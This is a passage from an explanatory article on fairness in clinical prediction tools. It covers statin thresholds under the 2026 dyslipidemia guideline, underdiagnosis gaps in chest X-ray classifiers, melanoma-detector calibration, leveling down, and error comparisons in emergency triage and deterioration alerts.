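- a penalty for departures from equalized odds, at five strengths.

Pfohl and colleagues then calculated net benefit for each group at both thresholds, assuming a statin cuts anyone's risk by 27.5%. No alternative consistently beat ordinary training. Some did better for some groups, but only because their scores were better calibrated near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted each model's threshold to correct for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

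A mild penalty for unequal error rates did little damage and even improved calibration, because the ordinary model had slightly overestimated risk in every group. A strong penalty reduced net benefit in every group. It pulled the scores toward the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. This would also explain the pattern in the smaller study. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit but also brought back the differences in error rates.

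In the larger study, about 82% of patients died, left their insurance plan or started a statin before ten years had passed and before any event was recorded. To compensate, the researchers gave more weight to similar patients with complete records, so the results depend on how well that correction worked. Still, two teams with some members in common but very different data both found the trade-off expected from the arithmetic.

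### When one threshold does not suit everyone

Pfohl and colleagues say their conclusion holds under three conditions. Errors in recording outcomes must not differ between groups, since otherwise a score can look calibrated when it isn't. There must be no limit on how many people can be treated. And at a given level of risk, treatment must be worth the same to people in every group.

The last condition can fail in two ways, and a second formula in their paper shows what happens when it does. Suppose a statin cuts risk by a constant proportion r, an event does harm L, and ten years of taking the drug does harm K, whatever the patient's risk. Treating someone with risk p then gains r × p × L and costs K, so the threshold is:

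t = K / (r × L)

With r at 27.5% and t at 7.5%, K is about 2% of L, so treating 48 people for ten years to prevent one event is barely worth it. If the drug reduced risk by only 20% in one group, that group's threshold would rise to 10.3%. If side effects were twice as harmful in a group, its threshold would be 15%. Using 7.5% for everybody would overtreat those groups, even with a perfectly calibrated score.

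This argument supports different thresholds, not equal error rates. The right threshold for each group would still depend on benefit and harm, and the error rates would match only by coincidence. The argument also requires evidence that the drug works differently across groups. Statins reduce major cardiovascular events by a similar proportion in women and men, so their effect gives little reason to set separate thresholds by sex.

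American guidelines already treat some patients differently for this kind of reason. In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a summary of the current guideline for the American Heart Association, Khan and Eaton note that lipid-lowering drugs help people aged 40 and over with diabetes, HIV or chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or higher even when their estimated risk is lower. Preferences also differ between patients. Someone who hates taking pills has a larger K and may reasonably refuse a statin at a level of risk where someone else would accept one.

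### The thresholds in use now

The equations and cut-offs in both 2022 studies are now out of date. In March 2026, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced their 2018 cholesterol guideline with one on dyslipidemia, or abnormal levels of fats in the blood (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026). Doctors now estimate risk with PREVENT, a set of equations the American Heart Association introduced in 2023. It draws on data from more than 3 million adults, leaves out race, adds kidney function, and covers ages 30 to 79.

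| Category | Ten-year risk, old equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT | Advice on statins in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Reasonable at ages 30–59 if 30-year risk is at least 10% or LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Reasonable after discussion with the patient |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Recommended, at moderate intensity or higher |
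| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Recommended, at high intensity |

By the formula, a 5% threshold corresponds to accepting 19 false positives for each true positive, compared with 12 at 7.5%. Most of that difference comes from the change in equations rather than a greater willingness to treat. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with outcomes for 6,098 people over about ten years. Only 50% to 64% as many events occurred as the old equations predicted, depending on the risk category. At that rate, people with a score of 7.5% had a true risk of about 4% or 5%, a threshold calibration error of roughly 3 points. Doctors who followed the old rule were therefore already accepting at least 20 false positives per true positive.

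With PREVENT, the ratio of observed to predicted events was between 0.81 and 1.15. The two sets of equations ranked patients about equally well, with values of 0.730 and 0.727 on a measure similar to the AUROC.

The guideline also drew on evidence from trials. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, the benefits of statins exceeded the potential harms in trials where at least 3% of participants would have an event within ten years. Blumenthal and colleagues grade the evidence for treating people based on 30-year risk as limited data, while they give the advice to treat at 5% their highest grade.

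Blood pressure guidelines made a similar change in 2025, adopting a version of PREVENT with an adjusted threshold. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, note that their earlier analysis found almost no net change in how many people qualified for blood pressure drugs.

### Who gained and who lost

The effect was larger for statins, and it depends on whether we count only the strong recommendations (class 1) or also the weaker ones (class 2), where the guideline calls treatment "reasonable". In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) applied the old and new rules to a national health survey of 24,199 adults. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each group who take a statin or whom the guideline would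 advise to take one.

| Group | Strong recommendations only | Including weaker ones |
|---|---|---|
| All adults aged 30–79 | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Black adults | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White adults | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian adults | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Ages 50–59 | −6.0 | +19.7 |
| Ages 76–79 | +34.6 | not given |

The first column amounts to 3.0 million fewer people and the second to 20.8 million more. Most of the increase comes from the new rule on 30-year risk, which more than half of people aged 40 to 59 meet. Spitz and colleagues estimate an increase of 11.2 million people, and the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports nearly 25 million. The samples represent populations of very different sizes, and the three estimates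 are closer as shares of those populations, at roughly 11 to 15 percentage points.

More men than women lost strong recommendations, probably because the old equations overestimated risk more for men. If so, the gap comes from correcting an error, and there is no reason to close it.

The figures for Black adults are harder to interpret. This group lost the most under the strong recommendations and gained the least when the weaker ones are counted too. Diao and colleagues attribute this mainly to removing race from the equations, because the old ones assigned Black adults a higher baseline risk. They warn that treatment gaps may widen, because Black adults already die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white adults and are less likely to get the statins that guidelines recommend.

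Comparing how many people qualify cannot show whether the change is a mistake. The size of a group's loss depends partly on how many of its members had old scores just above the threshold. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* illustrates this in primary care patients, with the threshold kept at 7.5%. PREVENT lowered average risk scores more for men than for women, but women lost a larger proportion of their statin recommendations.

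The important question is whether Black adults with a PREVENT score of 5% really have a 5% risk. If they do, and the old equations overestimated their risk, the people who lost a recommendation are avoiding a drug they didn't need. If their true risk is 7%, they are missing out on a useful drug, and the remedy is to recalibrate PREVENT rather than adjust the threshold until recommendations or error rates match. Diao and colleagues had no data on later heart attacks, so they couldn't tell which is true. Murphy and colleagues did follow patients, but only 111 of the Black participants had an event, too few to measure calibration near a single threshold very precisely. They also found that several warning signs PREVENT omits, including a family history of early heart disease, were most common among Black participants, which is a reason to suspect, but not proof, that PREVENT underestimates their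 risk.

A coronary calcium scan can distinguish between patients who have similar PREVENT scores. Among people with a PREVENT risk under 3%, Murphy and colleagues found that 0.9% of those with no calcium had an event, compared with 7.0% of those with a calcium score of 100 or more. The scan could correct some of PREVENT's errors in either direction, but insurance coverage varies and patients may have to pay $50 to $250. If Black patients are less likely to get the scan, PREVENT's errors will go uncorrected more often for them.

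## When is equal sensitivity the right test for a diagnostic tool?

A diagnostic tool looks for a disease that the patient either has or doesn't have today, whereas a statin score estimates the chance of something that may never happen. A patient whom the diagnostic tool wrongly clears may go home untreated. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that this error can be worse than naming the wrong disease, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who can use other symptoms and tests to correct it. A false alarm often leads only to another scan. When missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, the natural first check is equal opportunity, which requires the tool to find the same share of ill patients in every group.

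The argument for a single statin threshold also applies in principle to diagnostic tools, even if sensitivity then differs between groups. But a tumor or a collapsed lung, unlike a future heart attack, is already present, so a good enough test will find nearly every case in every group, whatever the prevalence. A wide gap in sensitivity is therefore more likely to have a fixable cause, such as poor images or too few training examples from one group. The cause can also lie outside the tool, for example if one group's disease tends to be at an earlier stage when doctors take the image.

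### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, and on all 707,626 images together.

| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 | 0.834 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 223,648 | 64,740 | 0.805 |
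| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0.835 |

For each image, the network estimated the probability of every disease on a list and of "no finding", meaning none of them. The researchers then took the patients with at least one of these diseases on record and calculated the share whose X-ray the network reported as clear, which is the underdiagnosis rate. The paper calls this the false positive rate for "no finding", because a clear X-ray counts as the positive result. The rate equals 100% minus the network's sensitivity to disease of any kind, so comparing it across groups tests for equal opportunity.

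In the Boston data, the network missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. It often missed disease even more frequently in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, it missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the Stanford data, the rate was highest for women and for people aged 20 to 40. In the NIH data, it was highest for men and for people over 80, but the estimate for people over 80 is based on very few images. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying.

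These gaps can be large. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained new models on the Boston images and found gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a gap of around 20 points between women in the same two age bands for a newer kind of model, a general-purpose one that works with both images and text.

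Groups whose disease was missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks were selectively labeling these patients healthy, since random error would have raised both rates. But some of these groups did better on a third measure. When the networks reported a clear X-ray, they were right more often for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones, because fewer young patients are ill. So the networks were more likely to miss disease in a young woman who had it, even though a clear result was more likely to be correct for young women overall.

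### The dispute over what the gaps mean

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that this design can't show whether the models are biased. One reason is that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the same threshold for everybody, although the groups differed in age and in how common illness was. At Stanford, 9% of X-rays from Black women over 40 were clear, compared with 21% from those under 40. For white women, the figures were 7% and 15%.

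A hypothetical score shows how much this can matter. It is applied to 1,000 Black women in each age band, with the Stanford proportions. The score is perfectly calibrated, gives every X-ray either a 5% or a 50% chance of being clear, and classifies those with a 50% chance as clear.

| | Over 40 | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with disease | 910 | 790 |
| X-rays reported as clear | 89 | 356 |
| Women with disease among those reported clear | 44 | 178 |
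| Underdiagnosis rate | 5% | 23% |

A clear report is right half the time in both age groups, and women with the same evidence get the same result. The underdiagnosis rate is still more than four times as high in the younger women.

Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the test data. If doctors have been overlooking disease in one group, the records wrongly describe some of its ill members as healthy. A model that copies the doctors' mistakes will look fair when tested against those records, while one that correctly spots the overlooked disease will look unfair. The researchers split each collection at random into training and test images, so any such mistakes would be in both parts.

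Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, published a second critique, and the original team replied to both that year. The team's 2021 paper already contains a partial answer on prevalence. If a model overlooks more disease in Black patients because fewer of them have the disease, the authors write, those patients are still at a disadvantage. They also give reasons for not simply setting a threshold for each group:

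- in small groups, the right threshold is uncertain;
- the number of thresholds multiplies as attributes combine;
- people don't always describe their own race in the same way;
- matching both kinds of error may mean deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

They accept that separate thresholds could easily equalize missed disease alone, at the price of wider gaps in false alarms.

Two of the team later worked on *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), which again found that an ordinary model trained on the Boston images missed more disease and raised fewer false alarms in Black patients than in white patients. But the model's AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. This supports Bernhardt and colleagues on the threshold, at least for that comparison, because the model ranked both groups'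 X-rays about equally well but the shared threshold produced a different balance of missed disease and false alarms in each group. The comparison by age was different, because the AUROC itself was much lower in older patients.

The records were also poor. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and when a radiologist on Zhang's team reread 1,200 reports that the software had marked "no finding", only 64.1% described a clear X-ray. The error rate was similar across sexes and ethnic groups but differed by age, so faulty extraction could explain some of the age gap but is less likely to explain the racial one. The deeper worry about the records remains, because rereading reports can't reveal disease that the first radiologist overlooked.

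If a hospital uses such a tool to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, a difference between groups in how often it misses disease matters whatever the cause, because ill patients in one group will wait longer. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for differences in age or prevalence by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but that the most effective remedy for wrong diagnostic labels, and perhaps the only one, is to label the images again. The problem can also lie in the image itself. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) notes that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on a woman's X-ray.

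The choice of threshold also limits what a hospital can learn from the 2021 rates. The researchers set the threshold to maximize the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value but does not account for how much worse it is to miss a disease than to do a needless check. A hospital concerned about missed disease would require stronger evidence before reporting an X-ray as clear. That would lower the underdiagnosis rate in every group, though not necessarily by the same amount.

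### Skin cancer: similar sensitivity, different false alarms

Closing a gap in sensitivity between groups doesn't guarantee that they fare equally well. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested ADAE, which won a 2020 international contest to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. One test used 603 images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, with a threshold intended to catch about 95% of melanomas.

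| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 307 | 296 |
| Melanomas | 32 | 63 |
| AUROC | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 97% |
| Lesions without melanoma that the program flagged | 127 of 275 | 176 of 233 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | about 19% | about 26% |

Sensitivity and AUROC are similar for older and younger patients, with sensitivity slightly higher for older patients. But among patients whose lesions aren't melanoma, 76% of older patients get a false alarm, compared with 46% of younger ones. If every flag led to a biopsy, all of these patients would have one unnecessarily.

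The positive predictive value was higher in the older group, because melanoma was twice as common among its lesions. The program flagged about three other lesions for each melanoma it found in older patients, and about four in younger ones. Whether older patients are worse off depends on how much a needless biopsy matters. If the biopsy is quick and leaves little scarring, equal sensitivity may be enough. If the lesion is on the face, or the patient must travel a long way and pay for the procedure, the hospital should also compare false positive rates.

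Overdiagnosis is also a concern in autism assessment. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes an algorithm that systematically underdiagnosed children from marginalized groups, whereas the original diagnostic measures had overdiagnosed children. Comparing sensitivity alone could make the original measures look better only because they diagnosed autism so readily.

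### The calibration problem that AUROC missed

Dominique and colleagues also ran ADAE on 10,982 images from the contest, 261 of them melanomas. The AUROC was 0.949 overall, 0.946 for women, 0.951 for men, 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for those 50 or over. The researchers compared men with women in each age band and found no significant difference, though with only 67 melanomas among the under-50s, they could have missed a moderate one. Many fairness studies of medical images compare only measures based on AUROC, which would have shown little difference between these groups.

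The researchers went on to test calibration with a method that doesn't need a list of groups in advance. It has three steps:

1. Train a set of simple models to predict where the true melanoma rate departs from ADAE's score, using age, sex, the lesion's place on the body, the hospital and features of the image.
2. Check on other patients whether the predicted departures are real, and add them up into a test statistic. A large value means that the score is wrong for at least one kind of patient.
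3. Shuffle one characteristic, such as age, among the patients and see how far the statistic falls. A big fall means that the characteristic helps to identify the patients with wrong scores.

The statistic was 127.33 for overestimated risk and 8.45 for underestimated risk, both statistically significant. Apart from the score itself, age was the most useful factor for identifying the affected patients. On the New York images, the values were 9.26 and 9.51, so the program no longer tended to overestimate risk more than underestimate it, but age was again the most useful factor.

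These numbers show that ADAE's scores are miscalibrated in a way that depends on age, but not how large the error is. The statistic also depends on how many patients have wrong scores, and the researchers tested for any departure from perfect calibration, however small. Before quoting the score to patients as a probability, a clinic would need to compare predicted and observed risk in each age band. It could tolerate some miscalibration if it used ADAE only to flag lesions and checked both error rates at its own threshold.

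### Leveling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) warn in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that training a model to remove a gap between groups often leads to leveling down, which means making groups equal by worsening results for the better-served group without improving them for the worse-served one. They give the example of a lung cancer tool that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The invented figures below follow their reasoning, with 100 cancers in each group.

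| Version of the tool | Sensitivity, white patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 40 |
| Flags more Black patients | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 30 |
| Flags more Black patients and fewer white patients | 80% | 80% | 0 | 40 |
| Flags many more Black patients | 90% | 90% | 0 | 20 |

Flagging more Black patients catches ten more cancers but also leads to some needless scans. Flagging fewer white patients then closes the rest of the sensitivity gap, but it misses ten more cancers in white patients and does nothing for Black patients. This second change would count as an improvement if we measured only the gap, even though it increases the number of missed cancers.

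Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why training methods tend to produce this result. Equal opportunity doesn't specify the level at which the two sensitivities must match, and developers usually ask for the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the predictions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy least, because many of those were wrong anyway. So the method turns some doubtful negatives into positives in the worse-served group and some doubtful positives into negatives in the better-served one. Raising Black patients' sensitivity to 90% would mean changing predictions the model is fairly confident about, which would reduce accuracy more. They cite a 2017 proof that for a well-calibrated model, helping one group while harming the other is the most accurate way to reach equality.

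They also ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard data sets about income and credit. Again, the toolkits reduced the gaps between groups partly by lowering results for the group that had been doing better. The usual reports would have hidden this because they give only the difference between groups, not each group's result.

Leveling down can sometimes be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing all marriage licenses until the validity of the state's marriage law was resolved, putting pressure on the state to let same-sex couples marry. A developer could similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority, to force work on one that serves everyone. When groups compete for the same few scans, one group's loss can also be another's gain. But when a hospital can scan everyone the tool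 flags, missing cancer in white patients does not help Black patients.

### What happened when researchers enforced equality

Zhang and colleagues tested nine training methods on chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford. Several of the methods penalize a model for departing from equalized odds, and the researchers gradually increased the penalty. A strong enough penalty eliminated the gaps between ethnic groups in false positive and false negative rates, but it also greatly lowered AUROC and made calibration much worse. No penalty at any strength improved the model's overall prediction quality for any group; wherever one error rate fell, the other rose.

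Other methods in the study were meant to improve performance for whichever group the model served worst. None did better than simple balancing, in which images from each group appear equally often during training. Balancing sometimes produced a higher AUROC than ordinary training. This fits earlier X-ray research, in which models often performed worse for groups with fewer members in the training data.

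Yang and colleagues found a more hopeful result for models used only in the hospital where they were trained. They built 3,456 models from the Boston images, covering four diagnostic tasks and six training methods. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models' rates of missed cases differed by about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Two methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC, both overall and for the worst-served group. One gives extra weight to the group with the largest errors, and the other trains the model to discard features that reveal a patient's group.

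The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model's calibration can be worse even when its AUROC is similar. Yang and colleagues found that, on the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration (correlations of −0.85 for age groups, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race) and lower average F1 scores. A hospital can accept that trade-off if it uses the model only to sort X-rays and has checked the results at the threshold it uses. It would be a bad trade-off if doctors read the scores as probabilities.

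Fairness at one hospital was also a poor predictor of fairness at others. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on five other image collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston reliably had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but gaps between groups were much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute they examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the fairer models in Boston showed only a weak tendency to be fairer elsewhere.

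One model trained at Stanford missed disease equally often in women and men there. On the Boston images, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving the women's rate 3.2 points higher. A purchaser who relied on the developer's fairness figures would not have known about this gap.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts. If enlarged hearts are more common in older patients at one hospital, a model can learn to treat signs of age as signs of heart disease, and it will then make errors where the pattern differs. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and patient attribute, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This selection method has limits, because some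 attributes are real causes of disease. A model that ignored sex when estimating breast cancer risk would be worse.

Reviews of attempts to reduce bias can overstate how well those attempts work. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, examined 35 studies from many fields of medicine, all published by November 2022. Of these, 85% reported that their method worked. But every study measured success by comparing groups, which by itself can't distinguish helping one group from harming another, and none tested its method in real clinical care. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of diagnostic tools, likewise reports the effect of each method on whatever metric the original study had chosen.

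Giving the model better training data is more promising, since adding images of a poorly served group need not harm anyone else. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses artificial X-rays whose features the researchers can control. A model trained on artificial images still needs testing on real patients from the group those images are meant to help.

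### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring the model to reach a minimum in every group, rather than equal results across groups. Zhang and colleagues favor a related rule, minimax fairness, which selects the model whose worst-served group has the best result. The three rules give different results for the invented lung cancer tool. Here s stands for sensitivity.

| Rule | In symbols | Versions it accepts (white / Black patients) |
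|---|---|---|
| Equality | s is the same in both groups | 80% / 80% and 90% / 90% |
| Minimum of 80% | s ≥ 80% in each group | 90% / 80%, 80% / 80% and 90% / 90% |
| Best result for the worst-served group | the lower s is as high as possible | 90% / 90% |

Suppose the 90% / 90% version causes too many needless scans to be acceptable. Requiring equal sensitivity then means choosing 80% / 80%, which misses 40 cancers, over 90% / 80%, which misses 30. Both versions satisfy the other two rules, which therefore allow leveling down but give no reason for it. Zhang and colleagues exclude 80% / 80% by also requiring a model for which no group could do better without another doing worse.

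Requiring equal sensitivity still rules out disparities that a minimum allows. A tool with 99% sensitivity in one group and 80% in another passes an 80% minimum, although it misses 1 in 100 cancers in the first group and 20 in 100 in the second. Once the tool passes, the minimum gives its developer no further reason to help patients in the second group. Choosing the minimum also takes judgment. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that there is no objective point at which catching more cancers stops being worth the loss of accuracy, and a developer who chooses the minimum may set it at the sensitivity its product already has.

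A minimum sensitivity also needs a limit on false positives, since a tool that flags everyone finds every case. ADAE would meet a 90% sensitivity minimum in both age groups in New York. If the hospital also capped the false positive rate at 60%, ADAE would fail for patients aged 65 and over. Changing the threshold might not help, because fewer false positives could mean more missed melanomas. The hospital might then use ADAE only for younger patients and leave older patients' lesions to dermatologists until there is a better model. A rule requiring equal results would instead allow the developer to raise the false positive rate in younger patients to 76%.

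A hospital can use the two approaches together. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard measures of equality as useful warnings and object to them mainly as targets. A gap in sensitivity is a reason to look for a cause. In the meantime, the hospital can use the minimum, with its limit on false alarms, to decide whether the tool is good enough to use.

Both require data from enough patients. The New York images included only 22 lesions from people with skin type IV, a medium-brown tone on a six-point scale, and three of those were melanomas. ADAE flagged all three, for a sensitivity of 100%. A program that finds only half of all melanomas would also flag all three one time in eight. Dominique and colleagues had no usable data for the two darkest skin types, so these images can't show whether the program meets any minimum for those patients.

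## Which errors should be compared in emergency triage and hospital alerts?

A yes-or-no diagnostic tool can fail an ill patient only by missing the illness. In emergency triage, a nurse or a program chooses among several levels of urgency to decide how soon each new arrival needs care. Triage in the United States usually uses the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (not urgent).

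Under-triage, which gives a patient too low a priority, harms that patient, who may get worse in the waiting room. Over-triage, which gives a patient too high a priority, mostly harms other people, because it takes up staff and rooms and, as *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* notes, worsens crowding.

Both errors are common even without AI. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals. They estimated that staff assigned about a third of patients to the wrong triage level and recognized only 66% of those who were critically ill.

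Over-triage raises a group's average assigned urgency and under-triage lowers it, so comparing the averages of two groups can miss both errors. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* examined visits for mental and behavioral health symptoms. Staff made both errors more often with Black children than with white children.

### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

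The invented table below has three levels of urgency, with 100 patients at each true level in each group.

| True urgency | Group | Sent to routine | Sent to urgent | Sent to emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Routine | B | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Urgent | A | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Urgent | B | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Emergency | A | 2 | 18 | 80 |
| Emergency | B | 12 | 8 | 80 |

The tool is right about 240 of 300 patients in each group. But it under-triages 35 patients in group B and 25 in group A. It also sends 12 of group B's emergencies to the routine queue, compared with 2 of group A's.

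*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) defines criteria for models that choose among more than two answers. Three of these criteria lead to different conclusions here. D is now the level the tool assigns, and Y is the true level.

| Criterion | In symbols | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | P(D=Y ∣ G=a) = P(D=Y ∣ G=b) | Met, at 80% |
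| Diagonal equality (equal correct rates at each level) | P(D=k ∣ Y=k, G=a) = P(D=k ∣ Y=k, G=b), for every level k | Met, at 80% for each level |
| Off-diagonal equality (equal rates of every kind of error) | P(D=k ∣ Y=j, G=a) = P(D=k ∣ Y=j, G=b), for every j and k that differ | Not met, with gaps of 10 points |

Diagonal equality is stricter than equal accuracy. If the tool were right about 95 routine, 80 urgent and 65 emergency patients in group B, its accuracy there would still be 80%, but it would correctly identify 15 fewer emergencies than in group A. Checking for diagonal equality would expose that gap, but it wouldn't show which categories the misclassified patients were put in, which is the problem in the table.

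Off-diagonal equality requires the rate of each type of error to match across groups. The tool assigns every emergency patient to one of three levels, so the three shares add up to 100%. If both error shares match across groups, the correct share must match too. Grazioso and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that off-diagonal equality is the same as equalized odds applied to all the levels. With only two levels, there is only one possible error for patients at each level, so matching the correct rates also matches the error rates.

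Many auditors reduce several triage levels to a yes-or-no question, and the result depends on which levels they group together. Suppose an auditor in the example compares "emergency" with everything else. Sensitivity is 80% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds, and the false positive rate is lower in group B (5%) than in group A (10%). If the auditor instead compares "routine" with everything else, the tool identifies 96.5% of the patients who need prompt care in group A, but 86.5% in group B.

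Grazioso and colleagues tested this simplification on data on income and student dropout. It usually made gaps look smaller, by up to 40 percentage points. Part of that difference comes from how the gaps are calculated, since the multi-level figure is the largest gap at any level and each yes-or-no figure covers only one level. In the income data, the worst of the three yes-or-no comparisons gave the same equalized-odds gap between the sexes as the full comparison, about 33 points. In the student data, with groups defined by gender and nationality status, the worst yes-or-no comparison gave a gap of 45 points and the full comparison gave 61.

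More levels also ease the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds when prevalence differs. With three levels, an informative tool can occasionally meet both. For example, a tool might recognize emergencies but be unable to distinguish routine patients from urgent ones. If two groups have the same share of emergencies and differ only in their mix of routine and urgent patients, the tool can meet both criteria, but only because it can't detect the difference between the groups.

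### Weighing the errors

Even off-diagonal equality ignores the order of the triage levels. In the example, the gap is 10 points both for emergencies sent to routine and for urgent patients sent to emergency, although only the first error is likely to cause a death. A hospital can correct for this by weighting each error by its harm and adding up the results, much as net benefit does for yes-or-no decisions.

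Suppose each level of over-triage adds 1 penalty point, under-triage by one level adds 5, and sending an emergency patient to the routine queue adds 20. Group A totals 195 points and group B totals 385. If every error counted as 1 point, both groups would total 60, so comparing accuracy alone treats all errors as equally bad. These weights are invented, but group B does worse under any weights that penalize wrongly sending a patient to the routine queue more than sending that patient to the other wrong queue.

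Waiting time needs to be measured separately. The tool in the example sends 190 patients to the emergency queue, and 30 of them aren't emergencies. Twenty of those 30 come from group A, and each may delay care for a real emergency from either group. The direct measure is the minutes before a clinician sees the patient, compared across groups among patients with the same true urgency.

Sample size limits how many kinds of error a hospital can reliably compare across groups. The five-level index has 20 possible errors for each group, and some are rare. If an auditor reports only the largest of many gaps, that gap will often be due to chance.

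### Alerts that compete for staff time

Hospitals also use scores to monitor admitted patients. One of the most widely used is the Deterioration Index from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score can prompt a visit from a nurse or a rapid response team.

Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, ran the index silently in eight Midwestern hospitals for five months, so that staff could not react to it. The study covered 13,737 patients and more than 5 million scores. For each score, they checked whether the patient went onto a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died within 12 hours, any of which they counted as deterioration.

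| Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Flagged scores to check per true case | Flagged scores per hospital per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50% | 2.1% | 48 | more than 500 |
| 63.9 | 11% | 8.2% | 12 | about 30 |
| 68.3 | 8% | 10% | 10 | about 20 |

(The last column is an estimate from the study's error rates and total number of scores. One patient can account for many flags, so a system that alerted staff once per patient would produce fewer.)

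The lowest threshold has the highest sensitivity, but it finds the most cases only if staff check every flag. If staff have time for 100 checks, they will find about two true cases at a threshold of 37.4 and about ten at 68.3. When staff can't check every flag, positive predictive value determines how many true cases they find. Positive predictive value also matters for fairness, because staff who keep getting false alarms about one group may start to ignore alerts about that group.

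Byrd and colleagues compared groups by dividing one group's result by another's, so 1 means equality. For patients under 60 relative to older patients, the ratio was 0.56 for sensitivity and 1.56 for positive predictive value. An alert about a younger patient was more likely to be right, but the index missed a larger share of the younger patients who deteriorated. In effect, the shared threshold seems to require stronger signs of illness in younger patients. A hospital could lower the threshold for younger patients and accept more false alarms.

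A hospital that checked only positive predictive value would conclude that the index favors younger patients. AUROC would not reveal the low sensitivity for these patients either, as its ratio was above 1 for every group except patients who chose not to state their ethnicity (0.93). The researchers also added the three ratios together, so a ratio above 1 can offset one below 1. For patients under 60, the sum is above 3, the value for equality, despite the low sensitivity.

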